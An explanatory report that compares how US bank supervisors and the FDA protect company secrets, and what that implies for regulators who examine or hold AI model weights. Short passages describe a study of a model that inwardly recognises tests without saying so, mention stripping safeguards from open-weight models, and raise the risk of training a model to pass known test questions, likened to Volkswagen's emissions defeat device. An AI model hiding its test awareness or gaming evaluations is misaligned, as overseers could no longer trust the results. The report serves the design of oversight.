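# How bank supervisors and drug regulators keep company secrets, and what that offers for regulators holding AI model weights

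## Why compare AI model weights with bank and drug company secrets?

Bank supervisors check that banks are financially sound, and drug regulators decide whether a medicine may go on sale. Both need information that companies keep from competitors and the public, such as a list of a bank's doubtful loans or details of how a manufacturer makes a drug. In both fields, detailed laws set out who may see that information and what they may use it for.

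Governments that want to examine advanced AI systems now face a similar problem. The files that hold a model's weights are among the most valuable things an AI developer owns, and some tests that officials might want to run require access to them. An EU regulation already lists model weights among the things a regulator may demand access to.

### What model weights are and why developers keep them secret

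The AI systems behind chatbots are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Model weights are the numbers in that arithmetic. A training program starts with random values and adjusts them repeatedly, using very large amounts of text and other data, until the outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights, some fairly standard code and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to behave differently.

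Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their weights for anyone to download, so the weights of these "open-weight" models don't need to be kept secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access through an interface.

Part of the reason for the comparison is that model weights are expensive to produce. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training a leading model in the tens of millions of dollars, a figure that is now dated. A rival with a copy of the weights would have the model without paying to train it.

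Developers also give a safety reason for keeping weights secret. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, but these safeguards only hold while the developer controls the model. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that people can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a developer who releases weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024), Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson add that copies spread worldwide and nobody can retract them, so the risk is global and permanent.

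Some critics question this. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics have said publicly that scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. The Next Web quotes a critic who attributes Anthropic's reluctance to its "corporate economic strategy". Anthropic says it does not seek a ban on open-weight models as a category.

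The dispute matters for confidentiality because it is partly about who a leak would hurt. If weights are only a commercial asset, the loss falls on the developer, and money could in principle compensate for it. A leak would also harm people with no connection to the developer if the safety argument is right.

### Why an examiner may need more than answers to questions

The simplest way to examine a model is to send it questions and read its answers, which evaluators call black-box access. This can reveal a good deal, including dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, and Bucknall and colleagues accept that tests of a model's behaviour do not strictly require deeper access.

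Its main limit is arithmetical. A model accepts so many possible inputs that an examiner can only ever try a tiny fraction of them, and has to guess which ones matter. As Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain, a finite set of questions can prove that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that none does. They describe three further kinds of access:

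- grey-box access, which exposes some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word;
- white-box access, which exposes all of them, including the weights, and lets the examiner retrain the model;
- outside-the-box access, which covers the surrounding material: training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

An auditor who can read a model's internal states can answer questions that its outputs leave open. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. By questioning the model, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern. An auditor with access to the internal states can also train a classifier on them to predict the user's politics.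 If the classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, that is stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way.

Internal states may also matter where a model behaves differently under test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines a condition in which a model's internal state reflects recognition of a test but does not lead the model to mention the test in its text. The researchers specified a model that emits an otherwise meaningless marker whenever this recognition occurs and never describes the test in words. An examiner who read only the text and did not know the marker would miss the recognition. Because the researchers built in this condition, the experiment does not measure how common it is in commercial models.

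Retraining serves a different purpose, which is to let an examiner test how easily a model's harmful abilities can be restored. Developers try to train these abilities out, but the abilities can lie dormant, and a few new examples may bring them back. The test results can help a government judge what a thief could do with the weights, and what a customer could do if the developer sells retraining as a service.

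Examiners also want versions of the model without its safeguards, because a model's refusal to help design a weapon does not show whether it could have helped. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal body that tests AI models. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

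Deeper access may not always make for a better evaluation. Google told EU legislators in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but they concede that methods for interpreting a model's internal states are imperfect and that some attacks that only question the model are competitive with those that use its internals. Evaluators may also be as short of time as they are of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about one week, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

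Developers have mostly decided for themselves what to show outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to queries and left to the developer's discretion. That discretion extends to governments. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its new model to AISI before release, although it gave access to similar US organisations.

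### Queries, in-place review and custody

For confidentiality, what an examiner can see is only half the matter. It also matters where the weights are while the examiner works. There are three basic arrangements:

- Queries through an interface. The examiner sends inputs and receives outputs. The weights stay with the developer and the examiner never sees them.
- In-place review. The examiner studies the weights or other internals on the developer's premises or systems and takes no copy. The examiner may sit in a secure room at the company or connect remotely to its servers.
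- Custody. The regulator holds its own copy of the weights on systems it controls.

Reviewing a model on the developer's own machines can be very thorough. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like on those machines but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison of techniques, this permits every test of the model that full white-box access does. They acknowledge, however, that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once.

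Leaving the weights in place does not protect every secret. An examiner who sees enough of a model's output probabilities can work out details of its size and design. Access to certain combinations of weights and internal states might allow someone to reconstruct the weights, though a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could also pass on what they have learned without meaning to.

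One advantage of custody is that the regulator can keep its tests secret. If the tests run on the developer's systems, the developer may be able to watch them. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because the evaluator and the developer each need something the other wants to hide. A developer has reason to check that evaluators stay within agreed limits, but by checking it may learn the test questions and could then train the model to pass them. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected the conditions of the official US emissions test and changed how the engine's pollution controls worked. They suggest that Volkswagen might not have been able to write the software if it had known less about the test.

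But giving a regulator the weights creates a second copy that someone could steal, and the regulator is a public body with legal duties of its own.

### Trade secrets and freedom of information

Those duties are the main difference between a regulator and a private evaluator. A private evaluator can sign a non-disclosure agreement and keep to it, but a government agency may also have to answer to courts, legislators and members of the public who ask for its files. Much of the recent work on secure access to AI models concerns private evaluators. For instance, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts about the risks of giving outsiders access, and expressly excludes government regulators and law enforcement from its scope.

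Trade secret law protects most company secrets. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner keeps secret, though US drug law uses a narrower definition tied to making a product. A manufacturing process can be a trade secret, and so, in the broad sense, can model weights. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in return for publishing the invention. Trade secret protection requires no publication and has no fixed term, but it ends once the information is no longer secret. The owner can sue someone who steals the information or betrays a confidence, but not a competitor who arrives at the same thing independently.

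Disclosure can destroy a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data that a company had submitted to the federal government, the US Supreme Court said that an owner who reveals a secret to people with no obligation to protect it loses the property right. The owner does not lose that right by giving the secret to a regulator that must keep it confidential. If the regulator then publishes it, the owner may win compensation, but competitors who have read the secret will still know it.

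However, the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone, including journalists and a company's competitors, request a federal agency's records without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and a requester who is refused can sue.

FOIA does not apply to private companies, so a document that stays in a company's own files is generally not subject to disclosure under it. Once an agency obtains a copy, the document may become an agency record, and whether it stays secret then depends on FOIA's exemptions. A regulator's choice between reviewing model weights at the company and taking a copy therefore has legal as well as technical consequences.

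### Why banks and drug companies

Governments collect secrets from many industries. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* lists aviation, nuclear power, food and drug safety, and environmental protection as fields where regulators supervise firms that have more expertise than the regulators have. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as combining information-gathering powers with wide discretion in using them, sometimes with limited oversight.

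Bank supervisors and drug regulators are useful comparisons because both routinely obtain company secrets. Federal examiners have inspected US national banks since the 1860s, and US manufacturers have had to submit safety evidence for new drugs since 1938. These regulators oversee many competing firms, so the same office may hold several rivals' secrets at once. Courts and legislatures have had to settle what happens when someone else wants the files. Charnock and colleagues already look to bank and medicines regulators, among others, for safeguards such as on-site document rooms, escorts for visitors and personnel screening.

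The two fields also protect against different kinds of damage. News that examiners doubt a bank's soundness can frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, even though no competitor could make anything with the information. A drug company mainly fears that competitors will copy its products. Model weights are closer to the drug case, but a competitor who learns how to make a medicine still has to make it, while a copy of the weights is already the working product.

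### Four questions to ask of any regime

Four questions make it possible to compare regimes that use different vocabulary and protect different things.

- How does the regulator obtain the information? A company may volunteer it, hand it over as the price of a licence, or give it up under legal compulsion. The regulator may take a copy or only look. This settles how much there is to protect, and where.
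- Who can force the information out? Candidates include a member of the public using FOIA, a party to a lawsuit and a committee of the legislature. A promise of confidentiality is worth little if the regulator has no legal ground for refusing them.
- Who else may use it, and for what? Onward sharing means passing information from the body that obtained it to another agency, a contractor, a court, a legislature or a foreign government. A purpose limit is a rule that information obtained for one task may not serve another. An AI developer might accept a safety test of its model and still object if the same agency, or a different one, put the weights to work.
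- What happens when protection fails? Officials leak and hackers break in. The law may punish the person responsible, compensate the company, require the regulator to tell the company what it has lost, or do none of these. For model weights, the answer also has to deal with copies that remain in use after the leak comes to light.

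## How do bank supervisors obtain secrets, and who controls them afterwards?

Three federal agencies supervise most US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises other state-chartered banks and the holding companies that own banks.

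Bank supervisors' examiners can see almost anything inside a bank. The agencies also control what happens to the information afterwards, and a bank generally needs the agencies' permission to show an outsider its own examination report. In 2026 the FDIC and the OCC proposed to relax that control.

### The power to examine

Section 481 of the US Code's banking title (title 12) lets OCC examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Section 1820 gives FDIC examiners similar powers over insured banks, and requires federal supervisors to examine each insured bank on site at least once a year, or every 18 months if the bank is small and in good condition. The Federal Reserve examines its state-chartered member banks under section 325 and holding companies under section 1844.

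Examiners do not need a warrant or suspicion of wrongdoing. A bank that refuses to cooperate risks fines and an enforcement order, so it has much less room to negotiate over access than AI developers have had.

Before an examination, the supervisor usually sends the bank a list of what it wants to see. The list can include:

- loan files, with the bank's own view of which borrowers may not repay;
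- minutes of board meetings and internal audit reports;
- business plans, and forecasts of how the bank would cope with a recession;
- results of tests on the security of its computer systems.

Examiners also produce secrets. They write a report of examination, which sets out the bank's weaknesses, and give the bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A supervisor's files therefore contain both the bank's documents and the supervisor's opinions of the bank.

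Examiners can read documents at the bank or take copies. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies said in July 2026 they would restrict the sending and storage of highly sensitive material, partly by reviewing it on site.

### Legally privileged papers

Examiners sometimes want to see a bank's legal advice. Attorney-client privilege normally lets a company keep its lawyers' advice out of court, but a company that shows the advice to an outsider usually loses the privilege against everyone. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question make no exception for advice shown to a government agency.

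Suppose a bank's lawyers have written a memo on whether its lending discriminated against some borrowers. If the bank gives the memo to an examiner, a borrower who later sues could argue that the bank has given up legal privilege over the memo and must produce it.

Congress dealt with this problem in 2006 by adding section 1828(x). Under this section, submitting information to a federal banking agency in the course of supervision does not waive any privilege the submitter could claim against others. The bank in the example can still refuse to give the memo to the borrower, but it cannot claim this protection against the agency that received the memo. Section 1828(x) now also covers submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, state bank supervisors and foreign banking authorities.

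The section only preserves existing privileges, so an ordinary business document does not become privileged when a bank submits it. It also does not settle whether examiners can require banks to show them legal advice. The banking agencies have long maintained that their power to examine a bank's affairs covers privileged documents, and lawyers for banks have disputed this.

An AI developer cannot rely on section 1828(x) when it shares information with an AI regulator. A developer that handed over its lawyers' analysis of a safety failure would need a similar provision to be confident that the analysis stayed privileged.

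### Why a bank needs permission to show its own examination report

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) is information that a bank supervisor creates or obtains while supervising a bank, and whose disclosure the supervisor controls. CSI includes reports of examination and the letters in which the supervisor and the bank argue about them.

Rules on confidential supervisory information (CSI) bind the company as well as the supervisor, whereas most confidentiality rules bind only the official who receives a company's secret and leave the company free to publish it. The Federal Reserve's CSI "remains the property of the Board" of Governors under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 261.20* (2020). Anyone who holds CSI, including a bank's directors and staff, needs written permission from the Board's general counsel to disclose it, unless the Federal Reserve's regulations make an exception.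 The same rule prohibits using CSI for an unauthorised purpose.

The OCC also claims ownership of its non-public information under its current rule, which it has proposed to change. A bank may share this information with its own officers, lawyers and auditors, and in some cases a consultant, but needs approval for most other disclosures (OCC, 2026). The FDIC, which has proposed changes in *Disclosure of Information* (2026), is stricter. A bank currently needs its prior approval for almost any disclosure to an outsider. The main exception is for certain examination materials that a bank gives to its parent company.

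These rules also cover favorable information, so a bank is not allowed to advertise an excellent rating. If healthy banks could publish their ratings, depositors would suspect that banks that didn't publish theirs had poor ones.

### The bank examination privilege

Agency ownership of examination reports does not settle whether someone suing a bank can obtain them. Shareholders who say that a bank misled them about its finances, for instance, would want to know what examiners had told it. The supervisor can then claim the bank examination privilege, which courts developed. The privilege belongs to the supervisor, so a bank cannot waive it.

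The privilege is qualified, which means that a judge can override it if the other side has a strong enough need for the documents. In a 1992 case, *In re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency*, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC held that the privilege covers supervisors' opinions and recommendations, and banks' responses to them, but not purely factual material. When deciding whether to override it, judges consider how relevant the documents are, whether other evidence is available, how serious the case is and whether disclosure would make officials more timid in future.

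A bank that receives a demand for CSI must tell the supervisor, which can then object in court. But the supervisor cannot order the bank to defy the court. After losing money on financial contracts with Bankers Trust, Procter & Gamble sued the bank and asked for documents it had exchanged with the Federal Reserve. Bankers Trust replied that the Federal Reserve's rules prohibited it from handing them over. An appeals court ruled in 1995 that Congress had not empowered the Federal Reserve to make rules requiring a party to disobey a court's demand for information, although the Federal Reserve could still claim the privilege.

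The OCC's proposal contains a similar limit. A bank could disclose CSI if a federal court ordered it to, provided that the OCC had been able to appear and oppose the order.

The main argument for the privilege is that it protects candour. The OCC argues that supervision depends on frank exchange between banks and examiners, and that banks would be wary of sharing information if it might reach the public. Examiners would also find it harder to give meaningful criticism, because publishing it could drive away customers and investors or start a run on the bank.

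This argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the frank conversations that didn't happen. It is also weaker for documents that examiners can compel. A bank has to produce its loan files whether or not it trusts the supervisor, but it can more easily keep quiet about a worry that nobody has written down. In AI, candour is a better reason for protecting a developer's conversations with a regulator about a model's weaknesses than for protecting the weights, which are the same however frank the developer is.

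### What the 2026 proposals would change

The FDIC's board approved its proposal on June 25, 2026, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). The OCC issued its own on August 3. Both agencies would let banks share confidential supervisory information (CSI) with listed kinds of recipients without asking first, but would still require case-by-case approval for everyone else.

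The FDIC and the OCC have both proposed changes to their disclosure rules. The FDIC says its rules, which it has not significantly revised for about 30 years, no longer fit the way banks do business. The OCC says its framework gives confidentiality too much weight compared with a bank's business needs and the public's interest in holding the agency to account. Both proposals would make it easier to release information after 25 years, and the OCC's would also drop its rule's reference to criminal penalties.

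### When a bank's own document counts as CSI

The OCC would define CSI by reference to FOIA Exemption 8, which protects bank examination records, and Exemption 5, which protects government memos and letters that would be privileged in a lawsuit. A document would fall under the Exemption 5 part of the definition only if the bank examination privilege applied to it.

Examiners can ask for nearly anything, so a definition that covered everything they had seen would take in much of a bank's own paperwork. The OCC would therefore exclude information that a bank creates or collects for its own business purposes, if:

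- the information is in the bank's own possession;
- the bank did not prepare it for a federal supervisor in response to supervision or enforcement;
- it is not, and does not summarise, a supervisor's feedback or enforcement activity.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gives the example of a bank's business plan. If the bank gives the OCC a copy in connection with supervision, that copy is confidential supervisory information (CSI). The plan on the bank's own computers would probably not be CSI, so the bank could keep showing it to investors without asking permission.

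The OCC would narrow its ownership claim in a similar way. It now treats all non-public OCC information as its property. Under the proposal, it would own the information in its possession, and would have a property interest in information held elsewhere only to the extent that the rule restricted further disclosure.

The Federal Reserve's rules already make a similar exception for banks' own business documents, and the FDIC proposes one too. Such an exception would be useful if a regulator held a copy of an AI model's weights. The regulator's confidentiality rules could apply to that copy, while the developer remained free to use its own copy, sell access to it or publish it.

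The line is harder to draw within a single document. A board paper might discuss both a plan to open new branches and an examiner's criticism of the last ones. The law firm Simpson Thacher doubts, in *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), that either agency's proposed exception would make things much clearer for internal documents that discuss regulatory matters. Model weights would raise this problem less often, because they do not normally contain a regulator's comments, but a developer's internal report on a government test of its model could also raise it.

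### Who could receive CSI without permission

The OCC's proposal would let a bank share CSI only when disclosure is necessary or appropriate for effective supervision, and the FDIC's only when it is necessary or appropriate for business purposes. Further terms would depend on the recipient.

| Recipient | OCC proposal | FDIC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates (companies under common control with the bank) | No confidentiality agreement; foreign affiliates included | No confidentiality agreement |
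| Service providers | US-incorporated companies with a written contract and a business need; confidentiality agreement; the bank keeps a log | Providers of customer services, advice or technology; confidentiality agreement |
| Outside lawyers and auditors | Same terms as other service providers | Confidentiality agreement |
| Candidates for senior executive posts | One candidate at a time for each post; approval by the bank's board; confidentiality agreement | Only after a job offer; confidentiality agreement |
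| Potential merger partners | Up to three for each transaction or series of transactions; confidentiality agreement and other conditions | Up to three in five years, and only if they are insured banks; confidentiality agreement and other conditions |
| Majority shareholders | Not on the list, but the OCC is considering it | Owners of more than half the voting stock; confidentiality agreement |
| Non-profit bodies, including trade associations | For combining anonymised data or for advocacy; collection lasts three months at most; confidentiality agreement | Not on the list, but the FDIC asks for views |

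The OCC lists US-based lawyers and consultants of a potential merger partner as a sixth category, and each would need their own confidentiality agreement. Under the FDIC's proposal, a bank could share with the potential partner's lawyers and auditors, but Simpson Thacher notes that the bank would still need approval to share with consultants and investment bankers.

The most detailed conditions apply to mergers. A buyer has good reason to want the supervisor's view of the bank it is buying, and the bank may be negotiating with several buyers at once. The OCC chose a limit of three potential buyers so that they could compete without the information spreading too widely. The FDIC's limit would count over five years, so a bank that repeatedly entered and left negotiations would reach it sooner, but it would not apply once the bank had signed a merger agreement. The OCC has asked whether its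 own limit should also count over five years.

Other conditions are there to protect the examiners. A potential merger partner would have to:

- be negotiating in good faith, and use the CSI only to assess the deal;
- acknowledge in writing that the OCC did not create the CSI to help with the deal, and that it will make its own checks;
- give up any legal claim against the OCC over the CSI, including claims that it was wrong;
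- agree not to refer to the CSI in any contract with the bank.

Without the last of these, the two banks could make their merger conditional on a better rating, and examiners would know that a very valuable deal depended on their opinion. The OCC also worries that examiners might then feel pressure to shape their findings to suit a buyer.

### How the agencies would keep control

Once a bank has shared CSI, the agency would rely largely on the confidentiality agreement. Under both proposals, the recipient would have to promise to use the information only for the purpose the bank shared it for, not to pass it on, and to limit access to staff who need it. The agreement would be between the bank and the recipient, but the agency could go to court to enforce it.

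The OCC would also require the recipient to return or destroy the information when the relationship or purpose ended, and either side to tell the OCC if the other broke the agreement. The FDIC has asked whether it should require return or destruction too.

Someone who received CSI without authorisation would still be barred from copying it or passing it on. If the OCC found anyone using it for the wrong purpose, it could order them to stop and to return or destroy it. This power is useful against a company that wants to stay on good terms with a bank supervisor. It would be less useful against a recipient willing to lie, because the OCC could not easily check that every digital copy had been deleted.

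Someone suing a bank might argue that the OCC waived the bank examination privilege by letting the bank show CSI to a merger partner. The OCC argues that people with a common interest can exchange privileged information without waiving the privilege, and that it shares an interest in good supervision with banks and their merger partners. It notes that "some courts" have extended this reasoning to potential business partners under other privileges. It is uncertain whether courts would accept the argument for the bank examination privilege, because the two sides of a merger negotiation also have opposing interests.

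### The case for more sharing

Small banks often hire technology companies, known as fintechs, to run parts of their business. For example, a fintech might design and run a bank's checks on new customers. If an examiner finds those checks too weak, the bank may be unable under current rules to show the fintech what the examiner wrote.

The American Fintech Council and the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA) raised this problem in a joint letter to the three agencies (American Fintech Council, *AFC and IBCA Letter on Confidential Supervisory Information Reform*, 2026). They complained that examiners' findings reach fintechs late, diluted or in a misleading form, and that each agency has different rules. They accepted that CSI rules help to protect candour and depositors' confidence and to avoid moving markets. After the FDIC published its proposal, ICBA (2026) said it had advocated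 the change.

The FDIC's experience supports part of the case. The FDIC says it routinely approves many types of request, and that requiring approval for these takes time and appears to serve no significant purpose. It has not seen sharing with affiliates put its information at risk.

The OCC argues that a buyer in a merger who does not know about a bank's problems may turn out to lack the money or skill to fix them. It adds that buyers need CSI so much that people are tempted to get round the rules, which leaves the agency with less control than if it openly allowed some sharing.

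It is less clear how much the present rules burden banks. The OCC received 102 requests about CSI in 2025, a small number for an agency that supervises about 600 small institutions as well as many of the largest US banks. But the OCC believes its rules discourage banks from asking, and the count excludes requests that banks never made.

The industry letter also asked for less than the agencies have proposed. It asked that banks be allowed to share narrow pieces of CSI with their agents, such as lawyers and accountants, and with partners who run the affected service or have to fix it. The letter makes a good case for letting a fintech read criticism of its own work, but that case does not by itself justify showing CSI to a job candidate or a possible merger partner. The agencies rely on separate arguments for those disclosures.

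### The case against

The simplest objection is that more people would hold the information, so more people could leak it. A confidentiality agreement lets the agency sue after a leak, but a lawsuit will not bring back depositors who have already withdrawn their money.

Banks may also find it hard to refuse service providers that ask for CSI. At present, a bank can tell a pushy provider that the law prohibits sharing it. The OCC acknowledges that providers with enough bargaining power could demand CSI as a condition of doing business, and asks whether its safeguards would prevent this. It has a similar concern about an exception it is still considering, which would let banks share CSI with each other.

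The FDIC would let a bank's holding company pass CSI on to the same kinds of recipient as the bank could. The OCC decided against this for now, because it does not supervise holding companies and would find it harder to check that they were using confidentiality agreements and keeping logs. It has asked for comments on the idea.

One document may also contain several agencies' secrets, because state and federal supervisors often examine the same bank together. In *Disclosure of Information*, a comment letter to the FDIC, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) warns that records that appear to belong only to the FDIC may include or refer to a state agency's confidential information. A bank could follow the FDIC's new rule and still disclose something that only the state could release. CSBS supports appropriate sharing of the FDIC's own information but wants changes to prevent such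 disclosures.

The OCC's proposal could make it harder for banks to share information with lawyers and auditors, which the current rule already allows. It would require service providers to accept the OCC's regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing the work itself. Simpson Thacher expects this requirement to be controversial and to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors.

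On balance, the agencies have a stronger case for sharing with people who have to fix a problem than with the others on the list. A service provider needs the examiner's finding to do its job, and the bank can share only that finding. A merger partner wants a broad view of the bank's condition, may be a competitor, and keeps what it has learned if the deal falls through.

### Where the proposals stand

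Both were still proposals in early September, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) had moved its comment deadline from August 31 to October 5, the same day as the OCC's. Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so banks still have to follow the existing rules.

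The Federal Reserve does not appear to have proposed a matching change, though Simpson Thacher thinks it may. In a January 2026 speech, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complained that banks and their employees face criminal penalties for unapproved disclosures even when sharing would make a bank safer. The American Fintech Council quoted this remark in its letter. If the Federal Reserve leaves its rules alone, a banking group with several supervisors could be free to share one agency's findings about a problem but need permission to share another's.

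## How do drug regulators obtain and protect trade secrets?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. Bank examiners have to ask a bank for what they want to see, but a drug company sends the FDA its secrets as part of its application for approval. The FDA therefore keeps its own copies of competing companies' formulas and manufacturing methods.

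### What a company has to file

Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section (section 355 of title 21), nobody may sell a new drug across state lines until the FDA has approved an application for it. The application must include:

- full reports of the studies that tested whether the drug is safe and whether it works;
- a full list of the drug's components and a statement of its composition;
- a full description of how and where the company makes, processes and packs it;
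- samples of the drug and its components, if the FDA wants them;
- the proposed labelling.

The FDA's regulations add detailed requirements for a new drug application (NDA). According to *Content and format of an NDA* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the company must explain how it synthesises and purifies the active ingredient, how it controls each stage of production and which tests a finished batch must pass. It must also file a master production record, which covers the steps and equipment for making a commercial batch, or a comparably detailed description. A competent rival with these papers would have much of what it needed to make the drug.

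The company has little choice about which evidence to send. It must report abandoned trials as well as completed ones, and any relevant information from other sources, including unpublished papers. While the FDA reviews the application, the company must also send safety updates, which include the individual records of patients who died during a study or left it because of a harmful reaction.

The FDA can also test the drug itself. When it asks for samples, the company generally sends them to two or more FDA laboratories, with enough to run every test in the application three times. This is closer to holding an AI model than anything in banking is, because the regulator has the actual product. But testing uses up the samples, whereas a regulator could run a copy of a model's weights any number of times.

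A company that objects to these requirements can keep its secrets by not selling the drug in the United States, but few companies with a promising drug would choose that. The FDA has bargaining power because companies need its approval before the first sale. AISI had no such power when Anthropic reportedly withheld a new model from it.

### The power to inspect factories

A company's drug application describes how it intends to make the drug, and inspectors check whether it does. Under section 374 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, FDA staff may enter a drug factory, warehouse or consulting laboratory at reasonable times, after showing their credentials and giving written notice. They may examine any records, processes and equipment that bear on whether the company is breaking the drug laws.

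These inspections exclude financial data, prices, most personnel records and sales data other than shipments. They also exclude research data, apart from certain data on drugs and other regulated products that companies must report or open to inspection. An inspector can ask how a factory sterilises its vials but not how much profit it makes on them. Bank examiners have no comparable list of exclusions.

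Within those limits, the FDA interprets its power broadly. In guidance on companies that obstruct inspections, it maintains that it may inspect whatever is reasonably necessary to achieve the purpose of the visit.

The FDA may also ask a drug manufacturer to send records before or instead of an inspection. It must describe the records, explain why it wants them sent, and confirm receipt. This saves a visit, but it also gives the FDA custody of records that an inspector would otherwise have read at the factory.

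In December 2022 Congress clarified that FDA inspectors may visit the places where a company ran or analysed its studies, copy the records, and access the computer systems that hold them. Existing limits on disclosing trade secrets still apply to what inspectors find. This inspection power is the FDA's closest equivalent to examining an AI model on the developer's own servers.

A company that refuses entry or withholds records commits an offence under section 331 of the same title of the U.S. Code. If it delays, denies or limits an inspection, its drugs also count as adulterated, so it cannot lawfully sell them. Before leaving, inspectors must give the company a written report of any insanitary conditions they saw and a receipt for any samples they take. AI regulators could borrow the receipt as a simple safeguard, since it gives the company a record of what inspectors took.

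For some medical devices, the manufacturer can choose a private inspector from a list that the FDA publishes. These inspectors cannot design, make or sell devices, and no manufacturer can own or control them. They must agree in writing to keep what they learn confidential, though they may share it with the FDA. They must also keep records of how they handle confidential information, how clients pay them and how they avoid conflicts of interest, and the FDA can ask to see those records. Governments that rely on private AI auditors could set similar conditions.

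### The criminal ban on revealing trade secrets

The oldest protection for manufacturing secrets held by the FDA is section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 (21 U.S.C. § 331(j)). The section makes it a crime to reveal information about "any method or process" that qualifies as a trade secret, if it came from a drug application, a factory inspection or another listed source. It allows disclosure to staff of the health department that includes the FDA, to courts hearing cases under the Act, and to Congress.

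Section 301(j) also prohibits anyone from using such a secret "to his own advantage". An FDA chemist who used a company's process in her own business would break the law even if she never told anyone about it. An equivalent rule would be important for model weights, because a dishonest official could profit from running a model without publishing it.

The ban is also limited to methods and processes, so an official who leaked a sales forecast would not break it. A separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, protects a wider range of business information.

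A first offence carries up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Repeat offenders, and people who intend to defraud or mislead, face up to three years and $10,000. Congress has since allowed larger fines through a general sentencing law, but these are still small compared with the value of some secrets. Barclay Butler, the FDA's chief operating officer, estimates in *Why Protecting Confidential Information is Key to the FDA's "Gold Standard"* that a single process or formula can represent billions of dollars of investment. Butler adds that improper disclosure can also lead to disciplinary action or a lawsuit against the agency.

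Section 301(j) also punishes leaks better than it prevents them. The U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* section lets federal courts order people to stop most breaches of the Act, but not breaches of 301(j). So a company that learns the FDA is about to release its secret has to rely on other laws to stop it.

### Trade secrets and confidential commercial information

The FDA's disclosure regulations, in the eCFR's *Public Information*, divide companies' secrets into trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Section 20.61 defines a trade secret as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make or process goods for sale, and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The secret must have "a direct relationship" to production. Confidential commercial information is other valuable business information of a kind that companies customarily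 keep in strict confidence.

For example, the method for coating a tablet so that it dissolves slowly would be a trade secret, while the list of customers who buy the tablet would be confidential commercial information. The FDA may not release either to the public, but section 301(j) protects only trade secrets, and the FDA has more freedom to share commercial information with other governments.

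Companies cannot decide what the FDA treats as confidential. Marking a document "confidential" does not oblige the FDA to keep it secret, or even to warn the company that someone has asked for it. Officials cannot promise secrecy case by case either, because the FDA may commit itself to confidentiality only through a published regulation. This makes the system more predictable, but a company with an unusual secret cannot negotiate special terms.

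A company does benefit from formally designating information as exempt from FOIA, which it must do in writing when it submits the information or within a reasonable time afterwards. If someone requests the information and the FDA thinks it may have to release it, the FDA must make reasonable efforts to tell the company, which then has 10 working days to object. If the FDA rejects the objection, it must wait another five working days before releasing anything, so that the company can go to court. The designation expires after 10 years. Even without a designation, the FDA should notify the company if it has substantial reason to think the information could be exempt.

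The company also has to help defend its secrets. If a requester sues, the FDA will require the company to join the case and to itemise the disputed records if the court asks for an index. A company that does not join risks losing the exemption from disclosure.

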